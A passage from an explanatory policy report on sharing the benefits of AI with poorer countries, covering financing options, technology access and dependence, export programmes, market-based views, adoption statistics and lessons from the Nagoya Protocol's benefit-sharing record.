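The request was only for voluntary options, so no country or company would have to pay. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several ways to raise money or make it go further. Development banks could add their own funds to projects. Bonds could raise money immediately, and donors' later contributions would repay the investors. Creditors could forgive a country's debt if it spent the savings on AI capacity. Most of these options depend on donors choosing to contribute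 or creditors choosing to forgive debt.

It is unclear how much anyone had pledged by late 2026. allAfrica (2026) reported in November that Guterres would leave office at the end of December, so the fund will soon need another advocate.

### Who decides the spending

O'Keefe and colleagues left this question open but sketched three kinds of distributor. A panel of experts could make grants to whichever projects did the most good. A trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary. A group of specialist teams could use AI to work on the United Nations' development goals, under a board of governments, companies, development experts and elected representatives.

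Giving everyone cash leaves officials the least to decide, but it may do less good. The charity evaluator GiveWell found that malaria prevention and deworming did more per dollar than cash grants. An expert panel could fund such programs, but it would need safeguards against governments and companies trying to steer the grants. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest secret votes, limits on what any one country can receive, and an outside party with the right to sue managers who misuse the money.

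They would also give companies some influence over the spending, to make signing more attractive. A critic argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. The managers would help direct profits that would otherwise belong to shareholders, which could give them even more reason to race. Keeping the companies off the distributor's board would address much of this concern, but fewer might then sign.

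Governments cannot always be relied on to accept such money either. The mining company Union Minière made large profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Fearing that these profits would lead to criticism and nationalisation, it offered the Belgian colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

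Rich donors can also attach conditions. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh often prefer sharing technology to sending money, partly because of the conditions and distortions that come with existing foreign aid. They point to mobile phones, which helped people in poorer countries earn more and get better information without the overheads of an aid programme.

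## Sharing the technology instead of its revenue

Supporters of sharing AI itself, instead of the money it makes, expect people to gain by using it, as they did with mobile phones.

Dennis and colleagues note that recipients can spend money on anything, so they may prefer cash to a gift of AI that costs the same to provide. Suppose a farmer would pay $30 a year for a chatbot that gives advice on crops. If the chatbot costs $10 a year to run, the farmer gains more from it than from $10 in cash, but if it costs $50, the farmer would rather have the $50. Sharing the technology therefore makes most sense where it is cheap to provide and people can use it.

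The other argument for sharing the technology is independence. A country with its own engineers, computers and models can decide what to build, such as tools in its own languages, and a yearly payment does not by itself give it that ability. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining payments with technology transfer and training, along with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

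### Using a model

Free versions of chatbots limit how much people can use them. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft charge less in some countries, but Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that did so in January 2025. That August, OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees (under $5) a month. A developer that set the price very low would lose money on heavy users, because every answer takes computing power. Customers in rich countries could also hide their location to get the discount.

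Governments or donors could pay the difference, as they do for vaccines through Gavi, an international vaccine fund. The sums for AI have been small. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million of financing between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. Cheap subscriptions don't help people without internet access. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study found that 47 percent of urban residents there had access, compared with 12 percent of rural residents.

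Open-weight models have no subscription fee, but someone still has to pay for the computers that run them. A small model can run on a laptop, while the largest need a server with several specialised chips. The main advantage of open-weight models is that local developers can adapt them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives the example of N-ATLAS, an open multilingual model from Nigeria. How much a developer can do with an open model depends on what its maker publishes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some makers release only the weights, while others add the training data, code and documentation. With the weights alone, a team can retrain a model that handles the team's language badly, but it may struggle to find out why the model does so.

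### Building one

Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Even training was once fairly affordable. The computing power for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, and the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the UN fund could pay for many models of that size. But $3 billion is less than half a percent of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing capacity and equipment, so the fund could support useful national models but not a rival to the leading companies.

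One way to share computing power is to build a common facility. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, suggests modelling it on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of its particle accelerators. Another is to give developers credits on a commercial cloud service. Credits are quicker because nobody has to build anything, but the donor can reduce or stop them at any time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that India's public supercomputers become the first hub of a shared system, which would offer computing credits, host models in many languages and train officials from partner countries.

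Computers are of little use without people who can use them. Only one in five AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022, so a country that pays for training may supply staff to richer ones. Dennis and colleagues therefore want local jobs as well as courses. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion programme for Kenya.

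Countries could also develop a model together. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would build advanced AI or spread access to it. They doubted that it would do much for development where people lack the education and infrastructure to use the results.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a narrower plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together. The Netherlands would contribute its chip-equipment industry, Britain its researchers, and Canada researchers and cheap energy. Belfield expects Washington to consult these allies but not give them a vote, though they could always leave. He compares the project to the Joint Strike Fighter, a warplane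 that several allies helped pay for while the United States kept first access to its most advanced features. A poor country with no chips, money or researchers to contribute would have little claim to a place in such a project.

The remaining option is to license the technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests patent pools for important AI techniques and open licences with safeguards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the technology transfer provisions of TRIPS as a model for controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms, data and applications. A government could also try to impose a licence on an unwilling developer. Voluntary and compulsory licences both have a long record in medicine, but a patent licence would not cover a model's unpublished weights.

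### Access in return for safety commitments

Governments may share more if they get something back. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) suggests that the United States offer other countries money, monitored use of its best models or military protection. In exchange, they would regulate AI at home, help keep dangerous systems from spreading, or give up the riskiest kinds of development. Dennis and colleagues compare such a deal to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons. Under another of Belfield's proposals, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their safety rules.

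A country will accept only if it believes the promise. If safety rules would cost it $200 million a year and the access it expects in return is worth $300 million, it gains by signing only if the chance of getting that access is better than two in three. Justen suggests starting with small steps that either side can reverse, or having each side deposit something valuable that it loses if it breaks the deal. Even these may fail later, because a country far enough ahead in AI could break its promises and lose almost nothing. Other countries might foresee this and refuse to sign.

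Larger concessions would need larger rewards. Justen doubts that money or access would persuade China to stop its most advanced AI development, because the United States could later keep the technology to itself. The United States might also have to share power, for example by giving China some say over how the strongest American models are used. Justen treats this as a separate step from benefit sharing, because it would change the balance between the two countries.

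Bargaining also favours countries that have something to trade. China has a frontier programme that it could halt, and Taiwan makes the chips. A country like Malawi has neither, so a scheme designed to buy safety commitments might offer it very little.

Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread, then ease the restrictions in return for concessions. The AI Diffusion Rule, a set of American limits on chip exports that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was partly meant to do something similar. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, one of its three purposes was to gain leverage for deals with individual countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

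### Depending on the supplier

A country can have excellent access to AI without having any influence over it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that what supporters call sharing may be dependency. They expect the United States and China to use access to win allies, much as they use foreign aid, and poorer countries to face growing pressure to choose between the two. They note that, despite earlier promises, countries that supplied genetic resources for health research have usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics.

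A government would be worse off for accepting the offer if it moved its tax office and hospital records onto a foreign AI system, let its old staff go, and then lost access in a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues add that a supplier could forbid the recipient to develop competing models or require it to use the supplier's cloud service.

Most countries import their aircraft and many of their medicines. AI differs mainly in how quickly the supply can stop. An airline can keep flying for a while after a manufacturer stops selling it parts, but a company can within minutes switch off a model that customers use over the internet.

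Governments have also become more willing to intervene. An article on Just Security, an American website on law and security, called the breadth of a US export-control order on Anthropic's models "unprecedented". Another Just Security article reports that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because US export decisions no longer follow settled rules.

T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think-tank group that advises the G7, describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible". It recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and infrastructure that several countries govern together. A continuity clause would help against a company that wanted to raise its prices or leave, but much less against a government that ordered the company to cut off access.

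Wiaterek and Snoeij put more hope in bargaining power. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, so it might be able to demand access to the best models and help building its own. Smaller countries might have to negotiate as a region.

The UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven recent international agreements and initiatives on AI governance and found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. Dennis and colleagues suggest treating a share in decisions about AI governance as a benefit in its own right.

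### Spreading dangerous capabilities

Open-weight models remove much of the dependence, since nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Security experts worry about them for the same reason. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall it if it helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Such harms cross borders, and poorer countries would have fewer resources to deal with them. Dennis and colleagues accept that the damage could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

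One reply is to let people use a model without giving them a copy. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes arrangements that let users benefit from a system without learning enough to make a modified version. In practice, the model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Justen adds that a government worried about sharing its strongest models could offer versions one to three generations old, or limit how fast they run.

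The risk of misuse is a weak objection to making chatbots cheaper. In January 2025, people could already use ChatGPT in all but seven member states of the United Nations. A criminal group can afford $20 a month, so a discount in Ethiopia would mostly add users such as teachers and shopkeepers who cannot afford that price.

The concern about misuse is stronger for open weights, where the added risk depends on what attackers can already get. One more release adds little risk if several equally capable models are free to download, but the first release at a new level of ability could add a lot. This is an argument for staged release, in which a company initially keeps a new model on its own servers and publishes the weights once similar models are common or defenders have had time to prepare. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*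 for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk.

Shared computing power raises a similar problem, because someone could use it to train a dangerous model. Cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers are running and block large training runs. Chips with built-in limits might do this more reliably, but they still need a lot of research.

Another reply is to share finished applications. A program that recognises crop diseases from photographs can't be used to write malware, and Dennis and colleagues think governments could fund tools like this immediately. But someone has to choose which tools to fund, whereas a general model can help with problems that no donor thought of. Narrow tools can also be unsafe, since some design proteins or viruses.

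Structured access and narrow tools both leave the supplier in control, which critics of dependence object to. A company could at least make its decisions about access predictable. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) describes frontier developers' access decisions as often ad hoc and opaque, and asks developers to commit in advance to rules on who gets access and when they would withdraw it. A health ministry could then judge the risk of losing access before it relied on a model.

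### What governments and companies offered in 2026

The main American offer is the AI Exports Program, which Donald Trump began with an executive order in July 2025. The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* describes the program's aims as strengthening the United States as a global supplier of AI, bringing partners into an American-led system and countering China. Groups of companies propose packages that combine hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. They had submitted 78 proposals by the end-of-June deadline, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Cailianshe (2026), a Chinese financial news wire, reported in November that the department had chosen the first 33 and would take applications for specific export deals from November 30.

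Companies chosen for the American AI Exports Program may get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal financing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The foreign customer still has to pay, perhaps with a loan.

Supporters of the programme are open about its political purpose. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, asked the government to prioritise countries that back American economic security interests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country which builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI also adopts American standards, and that the choice soon becomes "nearly impossible to reverse". Wiaterek and Snoeij fear much the same outcome.

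The Center for a New American Security (2026), another Washington think tank, suggests using confidential computing to leave foreign governments more control. This technology protects data even while a computer is processing it, so a cloud company cannot read the records it handles. It costs more than ordinary cloud service, and the programme could finance part of the difference for health, finance and defence.

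The same department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), also announced a rule on November 15 to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. Rules like this could make it harder to run a shared computing centre that uses American chips and serves users in many countries.

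China's most useful offer is its open-weight models, which are free to download. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell it. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, but within weeks the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions about them. China's government has also promised poorer countries AI products and help with infrastructure, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists "shared benefits" among its principles.

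These models weaken the kind of bargain Justen proposes, because a government has less reason to accept safety conditions for an American model if it can download a Chinese one that is nearly as good. They also pressure American companies to offer better terms abroad.

The US programme may change little by comparison. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it names no target countries and could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would mainly help countries that could already afford the technology.

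## Leaving distribution to markets and national policy

People who trust competition and national governments to spread the gains from AI see no need for a new treaty or fund. Some also think an international scheme would discourage investment and add paperwork, a common complaint about benefit-sharing treaties.

*How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that high profits support investment because successful projects have to pay for the ones that fail. Only 13.8 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials win American approval. If a drug programme costs $1 billion and has that chance of earning $8 billion, the expected return is $1.1 billion, so the company goes ahead. If a fund took a fifth of the $8 billion, the expected return would fall to $883 million and the company would drop the project. A levy on ordinary profits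 would create this problem, which the windfall clause largely avoids by applying only to enormous profits.

### What innovators keep

The best-known evidence that gains spread by themselves is Yale economist William Nordhaus's estimate, in a 2004 working paper, that innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from innovation. This benefit is the value of new products and methods to society, minus the cost of producing them. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, called this share astoundingly small and calculated that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

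Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from new technology innovators keep, using national figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 rather than data on individual inventions. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit or pass it on through a lower price. If innovators kept most of the savings, profits would rise sharply whenever productivity did. Profits rose only a little, and Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept around 7 percent of the gain. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals copied them.

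Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, and that amount falls by 20 percent each year. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the inventor's profits are worth about $23 today and the whole saving is worth $1,000. The inventor's share is 2.3 percent, close to Nordhaus's figure.

The estimate covers only the extra profit from innovation. Investors also earn an ordinary return on the money they put in, and that return could be very large in an industry that spends so much on data centres.

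AI might also differ because it has few sellers. If the inventor in the example kept $30 in the first year and that amount fell by only 5 percent a year, the inventor's share would be 20 percent. If the inventor kept $7 and rivals halved it every year, the share would be 1.2 percent.

Competition has cut the price of older AI quickly. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price of using such a model fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Open-weight models help keep such prices down, because any company with suitable computers can run one and undercut a seller who charges much more than the running cost. Sellers can still charge more for the newest models, which have fewer substitutes.

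Investors seem to expect the leading developers to do better than Nordhaus's innovators. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, and that is 2.2 percent of the benefit its AI will bring, the total benefit would be about $91 trillion, or most of a year's world output. AI may turn out to be that valuable, or investors may expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share.

Nordhaus's figure also does not show who gets the other 98 percent, which matters if AI replaces workers. Suppose an American bank pays 1,000 call-centre workers in the Philippines $6,000 a year each, then replaces them with AI that costs $2 million a year. The bank saves $4 million a year, and competition forces it to pass the saving on to its customers. If the workers find other jobs at $4,000 a year, they lose $2 million a year in total. The world is $2 million a year better off, but customers in the United States gain at the expense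 of workers in the Philippines, and the AI company's extra profit may be tiny.

### How far AI has spread

AI has reached poorer countries much faster than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That group includes India and Brazil but not the poorest countries, such as Malawi.

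Microsoft regularly estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The first row below comes from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported the latest figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
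| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap in percentage points keeps growing, but the rate in the North was about 1.8 times the rate in the South in all three periods, so both sides of the argument can cite these numbers. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that Microsoft bases the figures partly on data from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices. The figures for the South are probably less certain, because many people there go online only by phone.

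The gap among businesses depends on the kind of firm and the kind of use. One in five small firms that the World Bank surveyed in six developing economies uses AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share. Most of these users rely on them for simple tasks such as searching, writing and translating. Among formal firms, 23 percent in India and 43 percent in the United States report using some form of AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, and the difference is larger for advanced uses.

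Poor infrastructure still keeps many people from using AI at all. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, and about 900 million people there are offline. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. It also found that AI use lags further in countries where GDP per person is below $20,000 a year.

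Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft finds that countries whose main languages have little digital text use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The market closes some of these gaps. Microsoft attributed part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better, and use in South Korea rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in a single quarter. But Korean speakers are numerous and fairly rich, and developers have much less reason to improve their models for a language spoken by half a million poor people.

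### Institutions and the pace of change

Even good access may not change much if schools, companies and governments don't change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects on society to come more slowly. They think the pace of those effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve.

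Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want to ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations, rather than conclude that AI will change little. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags invention by decades.

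If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time to adjust taxes, training and welfare than some AI companies predict, which weakens the case for settling an international scheme now. But they do not want to leave matters to the market. They consider institutions an important source of stability and say that these institutions need serious reform. Countries with weak institutions may also wait longest for the gains because, for example, a clinic with no medicine to prescribe gets little from a better diagnosis.

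The World Bank agrees that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck, but it is more hopeful that AI can make up for missing expertise. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical images raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by 40 percent. Small, specialised programs like these can often run without a fast connection, and some run offline. Someone still had to adapt them. The World Bank describes a medical AI, trained on rich countries' data, that suggested more laboratory tests than made sense in Nigeria.

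### What a government can do alone

A government can get a share of a foreign company's gains by taxing its local sales. France's digital services tax has taken 3 percent of large internet companies' French revenue since 2019. Because the tax applies to revenue, a company that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit would lose 30 percent of that profit, and a company that makes a loss would still owe the tax. Companies can also pass the tax on to their customers, as Amazon did when it raised its fees for French merchants.

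A small country would collect little by taxing chatbot subscriptions. Suppose 200,000 people in a country of 20 million each pay $20 a month, for a total of $48 million a year. A 3 percent tax on that revenue would raise $1.4 million, about 7 cents per inhabitant. A value-added tax of 16 percent would raise $7.7 million, though the subscribers would probably bear most of it. People who use free versions or open-weight models create no sale to tax.

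Kenya's experience suggests that digital services taxes raise little and provoke the US government. Even rich countries have given way to US pressure. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Developing countries would find tariff threats even harder to resist because, according to the World Bank, they depend heavily on a few large economies to buy their exports.

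Competition law can limit how much power companies gain over prices. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Competition law is harder to use against high prices alone. ITIF notes that American antitrust law allows them, partly because they let companies recover the cost of innovation.

Italy belongs to a market of about 450 million people, which Meta would not want to leave. A competition authority in a small, poor country can't realistically break up an American company. Its strongest threat is to shut the company out, which would hurt the country's own citizens. The World Bank found that regulators in low-income countries also complain of inadequate budgets much more often than those in high-income countries.

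Governments have more control over what they buy. The World Bank advises them to buy models and cloud services from several countries and to make sure they can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything. Its examples are India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, payment systems that connect many banks and apps to one network. A health ministry could similarly build its records system so that any of several models could read from it. This would make it cheaper to leave a supplier that raised its prices.

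Governments can do a lot with a small budget if they buy well. If Rori's cost held at a larger scale, the $7.7 million in the tax example would pay for about 1.5 million students. But governments have to know whether a product works, and more than half of the agencies that the World Bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income economies had no way to evaluate how well their AI performed.

None of these tools reaches the largest profits, because the right to tax those stays mostly with the countries where developers have their offices.

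### Falling prices and concentrated gains

Critics of the market view can accept that prices will keep falling. A company can earn more while charging less if use grows fast enough. If the price of a service falls by 90 percent and people use fifty times as much of it, the seller's revenue rises fivefold. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, even though older abilities had become very cheap.

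The effect on wages is harder to predict. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies, compared with more than a third in high-income ones, and that it would improve about one in six. But the jobs at risk include call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software and finance, which have been a route into the middle class. Poorer countries could also lose export income. The World Bank is optimistic about AI overall, but its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) warns that without deliberate action AI could widen gaps between countries and concentrate market power. A United Nations panel also warned that AI's rapid spread may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026).

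Goods have become cheaper before while the income gap between countries widened. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times richer. British mills sold Indians cheap cotton cloth, one of the revolution's main products. Buyers paid less, but many Indian spinners and weavers lost their living, and the mills' profits stayed in Britain. Britain also ruled India and controlled its tariffs, whereas an independent country today can protect an industry or tax imports if it can withstand the retaliation.

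## What the Nagoya Protocol has earned and cost

Competition gives the people who supplied an industry's raw material no claim on its profits, though it may lower prices. The Nagoya Protocol gives countries a claim on the profits from genetic resources they provide. Under its bilateral system, each user makes a separate contract with each provider, as some people want AI developers to do with the suppliers of their data. The Protocol took effect in 2014, and in 2026 governments published their first national reports on what they had received under it. Two contracts of this kind that predate the Protocol had already shown how little money such agreements might bring in.

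### Two early contracts

In 1991, a year before countries signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, the American drug company Merck made a deal with INBio, a private nonprofit institute that was cataloguing Costa Rica's wildlife. INBio agreed to supply around 10,000 samples from plants, insects and microbes over two years. Merck paid $1 million in cash, gave about $135,000 in laboratory equipment, and promised a royalty on any product that resulted. The two sides kept the royalty rate secret. INBio promised a tenth of the cash and half of any royalties to conservation in Costa Rica.

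Merck's first payment came to about $113 a sample, from which INBio had to pay collectors and prepare extracts. The two sides renewed the deal until the end of the decade, but no drug reached the market, so there were no royalties to share. This result was unsurprising. Simpson and colleagues assumed that each species had a 12 in a million chance of success, and at that rate 10,000 species would have only about an 11 percent chance of producing even one success. INBio later ran short of money, and in 2015 it handed its collections to the National Museum.

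Costa Rica's government accepts that its contracts with drug companies in the 1990s brought no significant benefits, according to *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), a summary by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. In the past decade the country has worked more with makers of cosmetics, herbal medicines and supplements, whose products take less time to reach the shops.

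The other contract concerned hoodia, a succulent that the San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, had long chewed to dull hunger on hunting trips. In the 1990s the CSIR, South Africa's state research council, patented the hunger-suppressing compounds without asking the San. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in Pfizer to develop a slimming product. After journalists reported this in 2001, the CSIR negotiated with the San. Under an agreement signed in 2003, the San would get 6 percent of the CSIR's royalties and 8 percent of its milestone payments, which a company makes when a product passes a stage of development.

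These were percentages of the CSIR's income, which would have been much smaller than sales. If the product had sold for $100 million a year and the CSIR had received a 5 percent royalty, the San would have received $300,000 a year, or about $3 for each of roughly 100,000 people. But Pfizer dropped hoodia in 2003. Unilever took it up the following year and abandoned it in 2008 over doubts about its safety and effectiveness. By then the San had received less than $100,000. They had at least established the principle that a laboratory owed something to the people whose knowledge had led it to the plant.

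### From consent to payment

The Protocol set a standard sequence of steps for deals like these, although each country writes its own rules. A cosmetics firm that wants to test a wild shrub first applies to the responsible office in the country where the shrub grows. The firm explains what it wants to collect and why, and the office decides whether to give *prior informed consent*. If an Indigenous community has rights over the plant, or knows how to use it, the community may also have to consent.

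The firm and the provider then negotiate a contract, which the Protocol calls *mutually agreed terms*. It sets the payments and usually covers who may patent the results, whether the firm may pass samples to others, and what happens if academic research becomes a commercial project. One of Ethiopia's agreements included $50,000 upfront, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5 percent of net profits.

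Once the firm has consent and a contract, it gets a permit. The provider country can publish the permit on the ABS Clearing-House, the Protocol's public website, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate that the firm can show to officials at home. By March 2026 only 34 of the Protocol's 142 parties had published any permits. The firm may also have to report to a checkpoint in its own country, such as a patent office or environment ministry, when it starts research or is about to sell a product. Fewer than half of the parties have set up a checkpoint. The firm pays at the points specified in the contract, and the whole process can take decades for a commercial product.

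The steps differ between countries, so a firm that wants samples from five countries has to learn five procedures. In Cameroon, consent lasts one year and allows the firm to start negotiating with whoever provides the plant. Peru issues a resolution and signs a contract. Malta treats the contract as the permit, and Palau requires 14 elements in every agreement. France exempts several groups, including domesticated species. Twenty-one of the parties that had filed reports by March 2026 do not require consent.

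Royalty rates can also make a deal impossible. Peru sets the rate for using traditional knowledge at 15 percent of net sales, and its government told the CBD Secretariat that users find this too high, which may be why agreements have been hard to reach. On a product with $10 million in net sales and $1 million in profit, Peru's rate would come to $1.5 million, more than the whole profit, while Ethiopia's rate of 3.5 percent of profit would come to $35,000.

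### What countries received

In a study published in 2026, Van Vooren and Gevrenova added up the money that countries said they had received, using all 103 national reports that governments had uploaded in the first half of the year. Both are lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that advises drug, food and cosmetics companies on these rules. Sixty-five countries had access and benefit-sharing (ABS) laws, but only 22 reported receiving money. The total was about $54 million, including about $4 million for traditional knowledge. Five countries received some 92 percent of the total.

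| Country | Money reported | Years covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | about 8 | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | about 7 | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | almost 8 | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | about 7 | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | about 25 | $80,000 |

The other 17 countries shared $4.6 million, or roughly $30,000 a year each. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put the total for all countries at $6.2 million a year. In 2022 governments estimated that the world's spending on protecting nature was $200 billion a year too low, a gap more than 30,000 times that total.

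The CBD Secretariat, which has no clients to influence its count, got nearly the same result. It used the 96 reports that parties had filed by 9 March 2026, along with separate reports on the Convention. Twenty-eight parties said they had received money, and 23 gave amounts, which totalled about $53 million. India, Costa Rica and South Africa received 82 percent of that total. Because the two counts nearly match, an arithmetic error is unlikely, but both depend on what the same governments chose to report.

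Those reports are hard to compare. Some governments gave different sums in their two reports, and others used different currencies or covered different years, so the Secretariat took the midpoint between its lowest and highest readings. South Africa left out companies' direct payments to plant harvesters. South Korea gave no figures, to protect companies' trade secrets. India's report has the largest effect on the total, and Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, found it difficult to follow.

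India probably leads partly because its law also charges Indian companies that make ordinary products, such as herbal medicines, from local plants. A country could do the same even if no foreign firm ever discovered a drug there. But even India has raised little per recipient. The government reported that more than 10,000 local biodiversity committees had benefited from the payments. An equal split of all the money would have given each committee about $3,300 over eight years.

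More countries received money at the start of a project than from a successful product. The Secretariat found that 22 parties had received access fees or other upfront payments for genetic resources, 17 had received research funding or scholarships, and 12 had received milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. Some of the working agreements are very small. Bhutan received $35,539 for products such as massage balms and a herbal foot soak, of which $29,096 went directly to the communities that had supplied the plants and knowledge.

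### What it cost to collect

Van Vooren and Gevrenova think the money is expensive to collect, which may make small amounts not worth collecting. In their experience, a large company commonly spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year complying with ABS laws, and a few spend more than $10 million. There are over a hundred national laws, so a company needs staff and software to record where each sample came from, which rules apply to it and who has used it since.

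If four companies each spent $2 million a year on compliance, they would together spend more than all provider countries receive in an average year. If one of them used material from 40 countries, it would spend an average of $50,000 a year per country. The average country with an ABS law receives $96,000 a year from all its users combined.

These compliance cost figures come from Covington's own legal practice, and Van Vooren and Gevrenova give no data that would let others check them. Covington also earns fees from this work, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund that would replace some of these contracts with a common payment. Companies that hire specialist lawyers probably have the highest costs. Still, if only a handful of large companies spent this much, the total would exceed what countries receive.

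An AI developer that had to contract separately for text from a hundred countries would need similar systems.

Benefit-sharing also costs governments money. Between 2020 and May 2025, Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on its own administration. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put this at about 16 percent of the $2.0 million that Brazil has reported receiving, but that income covers about 25 years and the spending only five and a half. If the income had arrived evenly, administration would have used up nearly three-quarters of it in those years. Payments have probably grown since Brazil replaced its old rules in 2015, so the true share is likely between these two figures. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the law, reviewing applications or checking that companies obey.

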